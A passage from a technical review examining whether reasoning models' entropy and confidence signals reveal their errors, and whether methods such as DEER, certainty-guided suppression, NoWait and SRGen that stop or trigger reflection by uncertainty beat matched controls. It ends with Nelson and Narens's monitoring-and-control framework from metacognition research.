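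Any detector based on uncertainty will miss the errors that a model makes confidently, and there may be many of them. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of models that use tools, found long incorrect solutions with low mean entropy. Entropy also often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. The model evidently becomes more certain of how to continue once it has a result, but the result may be unhelpful, or the model may misuse it.

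Long reasoning may make wrong answers look certain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined six signals to select answers and found that the probability of the answer token had a negative weight in all four reasoning models, so higher confidence in an answer counted against it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the weight was −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off. The paper's explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability when it writes the answer shows how firmly it settled.

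These weights call for some caution because each signal's weight depends on the other five, so it can be negative even if the signal on its own is positively related to correctness. The combination also did not improve results on the four benchmarks the researchers had not used to fit it. The more solid result is that entropy over the answers from several separate attempts had an AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879. A single trace can show low uncertainty even when the next attempt gives a different answer.

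In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, while in persistent uncertainty, doubt accumulates throughout. They computed entropy and four related signals over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace and trained a classifier to predict failure. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, some early stretch predicted failure better than the full trace, and they labelled these combinations committed. In the other 9, the full trace generally predicted it best.

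The evidence for a sharp distinction is weak. Thoria and colleagues report that the early stretch did better in all 14 committed cases, but they had used that criterion to identify those cases. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also excluded combinations with too many or too few failures, including two where the uncertainty signals predicted failure worse than guessing (AUROC 0.40 and 0.43). Confident errors could be most common in those cases.

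In another test, on graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 attempts predicted failure much better than uncertainty in a single attempt. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of a detector's alarms are correct as it catches more failures, was about 0.78 for agreement and 0.42 for uncertainty. Combining the two raised the area by 0.026 to 0.045, so uncertainty may contain a little information that agreement does not. Agreement also misses errors when the model makes the same mistake every time.

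In *Beyond the Fork*, a student's blog post, Cui (2025) looked for confident errors at individual tokens by comparing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a stronger 8-billion-parameter one on the hardest MATH-500 problems. Cui counted a token as a "silent error" if the smaller model had low entropy but the larger one strongly disagreed. The more than 300,000 tokens included a dense cluster of silent errors, which were more common in solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

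But disagreement with a stronger model is a poor measure of error. The token with the highest score for confident disagreement was a line break, and other high-scoring tokens included a formatting bracket and the opening words "To" and "First". A larger model that merely started its sentences differently would also produce confident disagreement. The post is better evidence that confident disagreement exists than that it causes mistakes.

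### Adding doubt repairs errors and damages correct work

Stated confidence did not reveal errors, but it affected what the models wrote next. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the two ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and sampled eight continuations from each. Theron did the same with correct solutions cut off at similar depths, using only 95% and 10%. One version of the prompt gave only the usual formatting instructions, and the other also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its on-track rating was below 50%. The experiment produced 27,568 continuations, including those that kept the model's own ratings or added a sentence of doubt.

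With the usual instructions, a 10% rating at a wrong step led to a correct final answer more often than a 95% rating did, by 3.7 percentage points in Mistral, 6.3 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 22.5 in Phi-4. The two conditions differ only in the numbers, so the effect must come from the stated doubt, not the interruption. The sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the step's number in place of k, worked better, but its repair rates were only 13% to 43%.

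The same 10% rating at a correct step lowered the chance of a correct final answer by 3.5 to 18.1 points. With the instruction to re-examine, the loss reached 22.8 points in Llama. Under that instruction, the models used the language of backtracking about as often after correct steps as after wrong ones:

| Model | Backtracking after a wrong step rated 10% | Backtracking after a right step rated 10% |
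|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

As the uncertainty hypothesis predicts, the decision to go back depended on the rating and hardly at all on whether there was a mistake. But the models were following an instruction about ratings and were not reasoning models, so the experiment can't show that reasoning models backtrack for the same reason.

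### When a trigger is worth having

These gains and losses determine how accurate a detector has to be. Suppose a detector flags a step, and each flag triggers a reconsideration. Let π be the detector's precision, the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Reconsidering raises the chance of a correct answer by g when the step is wrong and lowers it by d when the step is right. The average change per flag is:

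πg − (1 − π)d

This is positive only if:

π > d / (g + d)

The table applies the rule to Theron's results. The gain is the difference in repair rate, in percentage points, between the 10% and 95% ratings at wrong steps. The loss is the corresponding difference at right steps.

| Model | Told to re-examine? | Gain g | Loss d | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
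| Qwen | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The Phi-4 figures are the least certain because they come from only 25 wrong prefixes and 18 right ones. The 9.1-point loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

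The detector in the invented example has a precision of 10%, which is too low to help any of these models. In Llama without the extra instruction, each flag would lower the chance of a correct answer by 10.7 percentage points on average (0.1 × 10.2 − 0.9 × 13.0). The detector flags wrong steps at 2.7 times the rate it flags right ones. Where 4% of steps are wrong, it would need a ratio of about 31 to break even in Llama without the instruction, and about 9 in Qwen with it.

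The usual ways of choosing a threshold can hide this problem. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses step entropy as one baseline for detecting factual errors and sets the threshold by Youden's J, the share of wrong steps flagged minus the share of right steps flagged. J does not depend on how rare errors are. The invented detector has a J of 0.31. A detector that flagged 90% of wrong steps and 40% of right ones would have a J of 0.5, but its precision would fall to about 9%.

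Theron notes that false alarms also accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a solution whose sixth step is wrong has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm. Theron overstates the loss by counting the other 23% as lost accuracy, since a false alarm does not always ruin a solution. If each false alarm lowers accuracy by 13 points, as in Llama, the loss before the error is about 3 points. Over the hundreds of steps in a long trace, though, frequent false alarms could reduce accuracy much more.

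Cheng and colleagues' steering results provide the figures needed to apply the rule to reasoning models. Lowering confidence added 15 corrections and 15 new mistakes, which is 2.0 points as a share of continuations from wrong answers (g) and 2.3 points as a share of continuations from right answers (d). The break-even precision is therefore about 53%, though changes this small may be noise. The results do suggest that both effects are much smaller in a model that often returns to the same answer, where a false alarm mainly adds extra text.

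### Revising wrong answers more often does not prove detection

Another way to test whether a model can detect its errors is to ask it to reconsider its answers and see which ones it changes. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five large models their own first answers and asked whether they agreed. On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On a task of rating film reviews from 1 to 10, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

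Accuracy on the mathematical questions hardly changed, even though a ratio of 3 to 21 suggests good error detection. Accuracy fell slightly in three models, stayed about the same in Llama-3.1-405B and rose from 94.8% to 95.3% in DeepSeek-R1. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models detect candidates for revision but often fail to fix them.

A simpler explanation is that uncertainty alone can produce such a ratio. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. On its first attempt, it will get about 88 right and 12 wrong. If it then answers every question again without looking at its first answers, it will change about 7 of the 12 wrong answers and about 7 of the 88 right ones. That is 60% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, a ratio of about 7, even though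 the model has not detected any errors and its accuracy is unchanged.

Tao and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation. On the mathematical questions, reconsidering was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh for four of the five models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They state that reconsidering never significantly improved results on any task, but their data include one significant improvement, for Claude on questions about the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%, p = 0.002). The prompt may also have encouraged needless changes by asking the model to agree or disagree. On the film reviews, a prompt that asked the model to revise only if it found a specific error reduced the damage.

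To test how well errors get fixed once they are detected, Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, and the table shows how often they corrected the wrong ones.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
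| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |

A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its errors. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did clearly better. Mistral and Llama did much worse, so they must often have kept the rejected answer or moved to another tempting wrong one. Each model was tested on questions it had already failed, so matching the guessing rate may not mean that it cannot correct its errors.

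The worse a model is at fixing wrong answers, the more precisely it must pick them out for revision to raise accuracy. On these questions, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so d is 1. If changing a wrong answer succeeds a third of the time, revision raises accuracy only when more than 75% of the changed answers were wrong to begin with. This is harder for better models because they have fewer wrong answers to find.

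Crowdworkers gained more from a second look than the models did. Their average accuracy on the mathematical questions rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and they revised less often. They may have detected their errors, or they may have worked through the question more carefully the second time. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Leaving a wrong answer without writing anything

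The most favourable evidence for error detection comes from *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. It studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations repeatedly through the same layers. The researchers could convert the activations into answer probabilities after each of 30 passes and see which option was leading.

Of the answers that the model abandoned when it backtracked, 72% were the wrong option most similar to the question, 22% the second most similar and 6% the least similar. These figures add up to 100%, so every abandoned answer in the count was wrong. Chance would then be one in three, not the 25% that the study uses, though 72% is still far above it. Either the model never left a correct answer for a wrong one, or the count omits the runs where it did. If it never did, that would strongly support the error hypothesis, because we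 would expect the model to abandon some correct answers too if uncertainty alone drove the changes.

The study also reports that accuracy was 34% higher in runs that backtracked, and concludes that the model is more accurate because it revises. If 52% of the backtracking runs ended correctly, the others were right about 39% of the time. But the two groups contain different questions, and the runs where the model never changed its answer include some where it settled on a tempting wrong option.

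The model was clearly uncertain in these runs. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, the entropy over the answers stayed high for all 30 passes. When they replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, entropy fell quickly. The study's three-step rule for backtracking sets no minimum probability, so with four options the leading answer may have barely more than 25%. If the abandoned answers typically had 30%, the model was still undecided and the change only resolved that uncertainty. If they typically had 90%, the model recovered from confident errors without any outside signal, which none of Theron's models did reliably.

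## Can output probabilities decide when to stop or start reflecting?

Several methods read a model's output probabilities while it writes and intervene when a value crosses a threshold. Some end or reduce reflection when the model is confident, and others trigger extra work when it is uncertain. Most of the papers report shorter traces, higher accuracy or both. But stopping early saves tokens whatever triggers it, and extra work often helps wherever it happens. To show that the gains come from using the probabilities, a method has to outperform one that spends the same number of tokens but intervenes at random or fixed points. Few of the papers make that comparison.

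### Stopping at a confident trial answer

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes early exit as predicting whether the reasoning so far is enough to solve the question. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, base this prediction on the probability of a trial answer. Their method, DEER, has four steps:

1. The model reasons as usual until it writes "Wait".
2. DEER replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
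3. DEER takes the highest next-token probability at each of the n positions in the trial answer and computes their geometric mean, C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
4. If C is above 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise DEER discards the trial answer, and the model carries on from where it was.

In the invented trace for 17 × 24, suppose that "Hmm" triggers the check as well as "Wait". At "Wait", the model has just proposed 398. If the three digits of its trial answer have probabilities of 0.80, 0.99 and 0.99, C is 0.922, so the model continues and finds its mistake. At "Hmm", it has reached 408. If the probabilities are now 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, C is 0.983, so it stops before trying the second method. But if the model had been as confident in 398 as it was in 408, DEER would have stopped it before it corrected its mistake.

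The geometric mean also makes the test easier for long answers to pass. A three-token answer can pass with a total probability of 0.86, and a ten-token answer with only 0.60. A long fraction could therefore pass with nine certain tokens and one digit at 0.60.

Yang, Si and colleagues report these averages over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science:

| Model | Accuracy without DEER | Accuracy with DEER | Change in length |
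|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 64.2% | 69.2% | −38.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 82.8% | 83.7% | −42.9% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 82.6% | 84.0% | −19.1% |

On programming tasks, DEER shortened the output of three distilled models by 64% to 80% and raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 made one more error with DEER on each of two benchmarks. Results were stable for thresholds between 0.9 and 0.97. With a much lower threshold, accuracy fell sharply and the output was only slightly shorter.

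Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from traces that would otherwise not have finished. Without DEER, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many traces probably reached the length limit without an answer. In one example from the paper, the model finds the right answer, checks it by a second method, gets a different result and keeps verifying until it reaches the limit. Stopping early would help such a model even if its confidence carried no information.

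The closest comparison to one at equal length uses a prompt that gives the model a token budget matching the length DEER used. Models mostly ignored the budget, but on GSM8K the 7-billion-parameter model happened to come close to it, scoring 88.0% with 892 tokens under the prompt and 90.6% with 917 under DEER. This suggests that the signal helps, at least on easy problems, though a prompt that hurries the model may also change how it reasons.

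### Discouraging reflection instead of ending it

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, leave the decision to stop with the model and make marker words less likely when it is confident. At every blank line, their method has the model write a trial answer on the side, without interrupting the trace. It then computes a certainty score:

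C = 1 − (mean entropy of the trial answer's tokens) / ln(vocabulary size)

The score sets the probability p of blocking "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and their variants at each later position, until the next check:

p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

A score of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because the score divides entropy by the entropy of a uniform choice over the whole vocabulary, which no real answer comes near. The table converts the scores back into entropy for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's.

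| Certainty score | Mean entropy of the answer's tokens | Effective options per token | Chance of blocking a marker word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.19 nats | 3.3 | 0% |
| 0.926 | 0.88 nats | 2.4 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 nats | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.12 nats | 1.1 | 90% |

Huang and colleagues' example of high certainty is a score of 0.926, measured in a geometric sequence problem just before the model writes the answer as an unsimplified fraction. That score corresponds to an average of 0.88 nats, which is above the cut-off for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data. The method is therefore lenient about what counts as certain, though the low blocking probability at that score partly compensates.

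The two methods can treat the same answer differently. If the other 0.20 for the first digit of 398 goes to "4", and the remaining probability for each later digit also goes to one alternative, the mean entropy is 0.20 nats and the certainty score is 0.983. DEER lets the model continue, whereas the suppression method would block a marker word such as "Wait" 83% of the time. It would do so 93% of the time for the more confident 408, so the suppression method distinguishes only weakly between an answer with a strong alternative and one without.

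Across the six models in the main comparison, the method shortened responses by 18.5% to 41.9%, while average accuracy changed by −2.0 to +3.0 points. Huang and colleagues also ran the most useful control in this literature, which blocks marker words at a fixed rate regardless of the model's certainty. They tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an American school contest easier than AIME, running each problem three times.

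| Chance of blocking a marker word | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 100% | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Set by the certainty score | 88.3% | 3,406 |

At a similar length, the certainty rule solved 106 of 120 attempts, while the two nearest fixed rates solved 98 and 96. These differences could be luck, especially as the attempts cover only 40 distinct problems. But accuracy falls steadily as the fixed rate rises, which makes it more plausible that blocking at random does harm and that the certainty rule avoids that harm.

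The control does not rule out that blocking marker words only in the later part of a trace would work as well as using the certainty score. Certainty probably tends to be higher late in a trace, so the certainty rule mostly blocks marker words there, whereas a fixed rate blocks them from the start, while the model is still choosing an approach. Cheng and colleagues found that steering towards confidence reduced accuracy less when it began after 5,000 tokens.

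Huang and colleagues also re-ran DEER and got very different results. For Qwen3-14B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Yang, Si and colleagues report that DEER raised accuracy from 70.0% to 76.7%, while Huang and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 56.7%. Huang and colleagues' DEER traces were about 900 tokens shorter, so their version may stop more readily. Their table also appears to contain a copying error, because one of the other baselines has identical figures for two different models.

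The models' unaided scores vary about as much. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024 in Yang, Si and colleagues' tests and 52.2% in Huang and colleagues'. DEER raised the first score to 49.2%, still below Huang and colleagues' baseline. Length limits and prompts evidently affect scores as much as the method does, so comparing gains from different papers is risky.

### Is the confidence signal needed at all?

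If most reflection is redundant, a method could remove it without reading any probabilities. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* tests this with a method called NoWait. The researchers listed the most frequent reflection words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B, including "wait", "but", "check", "again" and "now". NoWait sets the score of every variant of these words to a large negative number, so the model almost never writes them.

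In three reasoning models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, NoWait shortened traces on mathematics contests by 13% to 31%. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +6.0 points and rose about as often as it fell. The three methods have QwQ-32B and two benchmarks in common:

| Method | AMC 2023 accuracy | Change in length | AIME 2024 accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 92.5% → 95.0% | −15% | 66.7% → 70.0% | −7% |
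| Certainty-guided suppression | 89.1% → 93.3% | −34% | 71.1% → 68.9% | −26% |
| NoWait | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30% | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |

Certainty-guided suppression and NoWait changed accuracy by almost the same amount on both benchmarks. The certainty-guided method saved somewhat more tokens, even though it blocks fewer words, and only some of the time. For this model, these results give little evidence that using confidence to decide when to block words protects accuracy.

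The signal seems to matter more in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where always blocking marker words lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. Size probably doesn't fully explain this, because accuracy barely changed when Ding and colleagues penalised a similar list in an even smaller DeepSeek model. That may be because they lowered the words' probability instead of banning them.

A model can still reflect when certain words are banned. In one trace under NoWait, Qwen3-32B identified an extraneous root of an equation and discarded it. NoWait did worse outside mathematics. It shortened the traces of Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, by 49% on average, but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and by 7.3 points on the hardest of the four benchmarks. A confidence signal could help with image reasoning, but none of these studies tested this.

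### Other signals for stopping

Generating a full trial answer at every "Wait" or blank line takes extra computation. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) proposes a signal that takes less. At each line break, the method inserts the tag that closes the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token. This entropy tracked how often the model would answer correctly if it stopped there.

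Entropy at the line break without the tag was much less informative. The study suggests that this entropy reflects the stage of reasoning, such as whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to start revising again. Adding the tag makes the probabilities depend on the answer instead of the next step.

The probability of "Wait" can also be used to decide when to suppress reflection. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes reflections that only confirm what the model has already written from other reflections. The first words of the confirming reflections tended to have lower probabilities, so the method sets the probability of "Wait" to zero whenever it falls below a threshold. Thresholds up to 0.3 removed confirming reflections with little effect on the others, partly because the model could still start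 a needed reflection with a different word.

This result runs against the simplest form of the uncertainty hypothesis. When the probability is split between "Wait" and other words, the check that follows tends to be redundant, whereas a near-certain "Wait" is more likely to open a different kind of reflection. The result also limits what the method can save just after an answer proposal, where Cheng and colleagues found that marker words usually have a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.95 after 60 proposals and 0.05 after another 40, the model will write it about 59 times, and a threshold of 0.3 will remove only about two of those. Most of the savings must come from elsewhere in the trace.

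A third option is to train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its current answer is right. Yang, Si and colleagues compare DEER with another group's early-exit probe. They report about 80% accuracy on MATH-500 for the probe and 95% for DEER, and conclude that models can already assess their own answers. But the 95% is the share of DEER's early exits in Qwen3 models that gave a right answer. Qwen3-14B answers about 94% of MATH-500 correctly, so a method that stopped at random could score almost as high. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether probabilities or activations are the better guide.

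More recent work questions whether a model's probabilities are reliable at all. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and that this gets worse as they reason longer. Its method instead has the model judge whether its reasoning is sufficient to derive the answer, and then skips further checks for a set number of tokens. This replaces answer confidence with something closer to verbalised confidence. In Theron's experiments, verbalised confidence barely changed at errors, although those models were not trained to write long reasoning traces.

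Yang, Si and colleagues report that their confidence rule, DEER, stopped a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model early on 87.6% of MATH-500 problems, and that 93.4% of those answers were right. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, so the model must have been right on only about 63% of the remaining problems. Confidence therefore separates easier problems from harder ones quite well. But more than half of the errors, about 5.8 of 10.4 percentage points, came from answers that had passed the 0.95 confidence threshold.

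### Training the model to drop late branches

Unlike the methods so far, *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* changes the model itself, using reinforcement learning to train it to reflect less. The idea came from a truncation test on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers split each MATH-500 trace at its high-entropy points, discarded the last few segments and had the model answer from what remained. Dropping the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

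The test shows that the end of a trace is mostly redundant. It does not show that entropy is a good way to choose where to cut, because the researchers did not compare it with removing the last quarter of each trace at an arbitrary sentence break. The method also could not work as a stopping rule, because the last segment cannot be identified until the trace is finished.

In training, the model writes eight responses to each question. Each response gets a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The advantage A of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ordinarily every token in a response gets the same advantage, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. Adaptive Entropy-Sparing lowers the advantage of a token when all of these hold: the response is right, the token lies beyond the length of the shortest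 right response in the group, and its entropy is in the top 10% for that response. For those tokens:

A′ = A − βηλ

Here β is 2, η rises with the length of the response relative to the others in the group, and λ depends on the token's position in the excess part. If six of the eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.5 and A is about 0.58 for each correct response. A token with η and λ both at 1 then has an A′ of −1.42, so training makes it less likely even though the answer was right. Incorrect responses keep their original advantages, and so do uncertain tokens early in a trace, where exploration may be useful.

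On four mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output length fell by 52.9%, and its accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average output length fell by 46.7%, and its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. Output length fell by similar amounts on harder and non-mathematical questions.

One control penalised the same number of tokens as the full method but chose them at random. On MATH-500, it reached 88.5% accuracy with 1,734 tokens, against 91.7% with 2,103 for the full method. Part of this gap may be due to the shorter responses. When the researchers penalised the top 40% of tokens by entropy instead of the top 10%, average length on mathematics fell by 449 tokens and accuracy by 0.9 points. At that rate, the 369-token difference would explain about 0.7 of the 3.2 points. Choosing tokens by entropy therefore probably does help accuracy,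 though the random control covers only one benchmark and the 7-billion-parameter model.

The paper also offers a model of why entropy predicts long traces. If B = exp(H) is the effective number of options at a position, it assumes that the probability of starting a round of verification is:

q = 1 − exp(−αB)

With α at 0.1, a position with one option has a 10% chance of starting verification, and a position with four options has a 33% chance. The formula behind these figures expresses the token-level uncertainty hypothesis, but it is an assumption, not a finding. Better evidence comes from comparing correct responses to the same question, where the longer ones had higher average entropy than the shortest. This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it cannot show whether uncertainty lengthened the responses or the additional checking raised their entropy.

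The method does not target loops in which the model repeats itself with low entropy. The researchers found few of these, but Pipis and colleagues' results suggest they are common in small distilled models at low temperatures.

### Starting work at an entropy spike

Methods that start reflection face a harder task, because most uncertain positions have nothing wrong with them. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, intervene at single tokens with a method called SRGen. Before each token, SRGen compares the entropy H with recent values:

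H > μ + 4σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy over the previous 25 tokens. If μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.20, the threshold is 0.90 nats. A relative threshold accounts for the large differences in normal entropy levels between models.

When entropy crosses the threshold, SRGen pauses and computes a small correction to the activation from which the model predicts the next token. It uses three steps of gradient descent to find a correction that reduces the next token's entropy while keeping the probability of the text already written high. Mu and colleagues found that putting about 95% of the weight on preserving the probability of the earlier text worked well. The model then samples one token from the corrected probabilities, and SRGen discards the correction.

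In one SRGen example, the question gives the sum of the first N positive odd numbers as 121 and asks for N. Without SRGen, the model began by restating the question as one about even numbers, and it answered 10. SRGen changed the word after "the first N positive" from "even" to "odd", and the model correctly answered 11.

The intervention makes the model more decisive about the next word. Despite the method's name, it doesn't make the model reconsider anything it has written. In the example above, choosing between "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Hence", at 1.28 nats, would trigger the method even though the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. The words that triggered it most often include "the", "so", "but", "that" and "maybe".

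SRGen nonetheless improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, with five attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 49.3% to 61.3% and Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 82.7%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 1.3 to 2.2 points. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the method took 17% more time and produced 11% more tokens. When Mu and colleagues sampled many answers per problem, the majority answer was right more often with SRGen, but the chance that at least one answer was right converged to that of the unaided model. SRGen seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve others.

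Mu and colleagues compared SRGen with SLOT, which computes one correction from the question and applies it throughout, regardless of entropy. SLOT used 6% fewer tokens than SRGen. On MATH-500, SRGen beat SLOT by 5.2 and 2.2 points with two models and by 0.4 points with the other two. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the two methods tied with two models, and SRGen solved one or two more problems with the others. Mu and colleagues did not test SRGen's correction at random positions.

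The paper's tests of its settings also raise doubts about why the method helps. On 100 problems, accuracy rose from 64% to between 70% and 72% whether the method took one gradient step or nine, and whether the steps were small or ten times larger. Accuracy also rose when either of the two goals was dropped. If such different corrections all help by about the same amount, part of the benefit may come from disturbing the model's choice at that point. The model always took the most likely token in these tests, so any disturbance that changes one token can change the reasoning that follows. Applying a random correction at the same positions would show whether the content of the correction matters, and applying the real correction at random positions would show whether choosing positions by entropy matters.

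### Searching from the first uncertain token

PREGU, a method by Da Luz and colleagues, uses an entropy threshold to decide where to begin a search. The model writes five partial solutions, stopping each one when entropy first reaches the 3-bit threshold described earlier. At each stopping point, PREGU adds random noise to the vector that represents the next token, creating several slight variations, and the model completes each one. The model then scores every completion for coherence and correctness. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation uses the scores to choose which variations to try next, and PREGU returns the answer with the highest score.

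PREGU takes its search from an earlier method, Soft Reasoning, which varies only the first token of the response and is therefore a natural fixed-position control. PREGU did better in most cases. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 35.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 25.8% to 32.7% for Mistral-7B. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 87.4%.

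But PREGU searches from five partial solutions, so it may well do several times as much computation. Da Luz and colleagues leave measuring this for future research. A fair control would stop five partial solutions at random points and search from those. If that worked as well, the gain would come from having several starting points. The model also judges its own answers, so the search can select a wrong answer that the model is confident in.

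### A control with the same number of tokens

Researchers could test a stopping rule against a matched control with almost no extra computation. They would record the token at which the rule stopped each problem, shuffle these positions among problems from the same benchmark, and stop each trace at its new position. The average length would be nearly the same, differing only because some traces would finish before their assigned position, but confidence would no longer determine where each trace stops. If DEER scored 89.6% and the shuffled version 85%, using confidence to choose the stopping points would have added 4.6 points. A second version could shuffle positions only among problems for which the model writes traces of similar length without the stopping rule. This would show whether confidence adds anything beyond what the difficulty of the problem explains.

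Methods that use uncertainty to trigger reflection need a control that intervenes equally often and at the same kinds of positions. Entropy is usually high at the start of a sentence, whereas randomly chosen tokens would mostly fall in the middle of words, numbers and formulas, where an intervention can do little good. Comparing uncertain sentence openings with confident ones would be a fairer test of whether uncertainty is a useful trigger.

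### What the savings reveal about the model's own stopping

The success of early exit is evidence against the claim that models backtrack only when they have low confidence in an answer. DEER checks the model's confidence in a trial answer only where the model has written "Wait". In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it found a trial answer above the confidence threshold in 87.6% of MATH-500 traces. Stopping there cut average length by about a third, so much of the model's reasoning came after it could already give an answer with high probability.

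DEER may overstate the model's confidence. Its prompt forces the model to commit to an answer, and the answer's digits may have high probabilities even if the model's activations encode some uncertainty. The latent confidence that Cheng and colleagues measure might still be low. Researchers could test this by comparing latent confidence with the answer's probabilities at each "Wait" where DEER stops.

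Without such a measurement, confidence most plausibly influences when a model stops but does not determine it. Cheng and colleagues showed that lowering confidence makes a model more likely to reopen an answer, and DEER's savings show that models often reopen answers without having their confidence lowered.

SRGen and PREGU provide less evidence about backtracking. Their gains suggest that the text after an uncertain token can go well or badly, and that steering the model or searching at that point can make a good continuation more likely. Neither study tested whether the model would have backtracked there without intervention.

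## Is responding to uncertainty a form of self-monitoring in people and animals?

Someone who stops or checks again because they are uncertain seems to be monitoring their own thinking, but may only be reacting to difficult material. Psychologists who research metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, have studied people who notice their mistakes and animals that decline difficult tests. They disagree about how much self-knowledge either ability requires.

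### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) set out a framework that researchers still use. It divides a thinking system into an object-level, which does the work, such as memorising a list of words, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, it flows the other way and can start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. A speaker learns nothing about the other end of the line by speaking alone, so control needs a separate source of information.

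They also describe systems that lack part of this structure. A spy may know everything about an organisation but be unable to influence it. Two department heads may tell each other about their departments, but neither is at a higher level than the other.

In Nelson and Narens's account of studying, a student decides how well they need to know each word, judges after each attempt how well they know it, and moves on when the judgement reaches the target. The judgement can be badly wrong. In one experiment, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens count even inaccurate judgements as self-monitoring, because they affect what the person does next.

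Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) report that monitoring guides control and control also guides monitoring, sometimes in the same situation. For example, a learner may spend longer on a word because it seems hard, and then infer from the time they spent that it is hard.

### Detecting errors without an error detector

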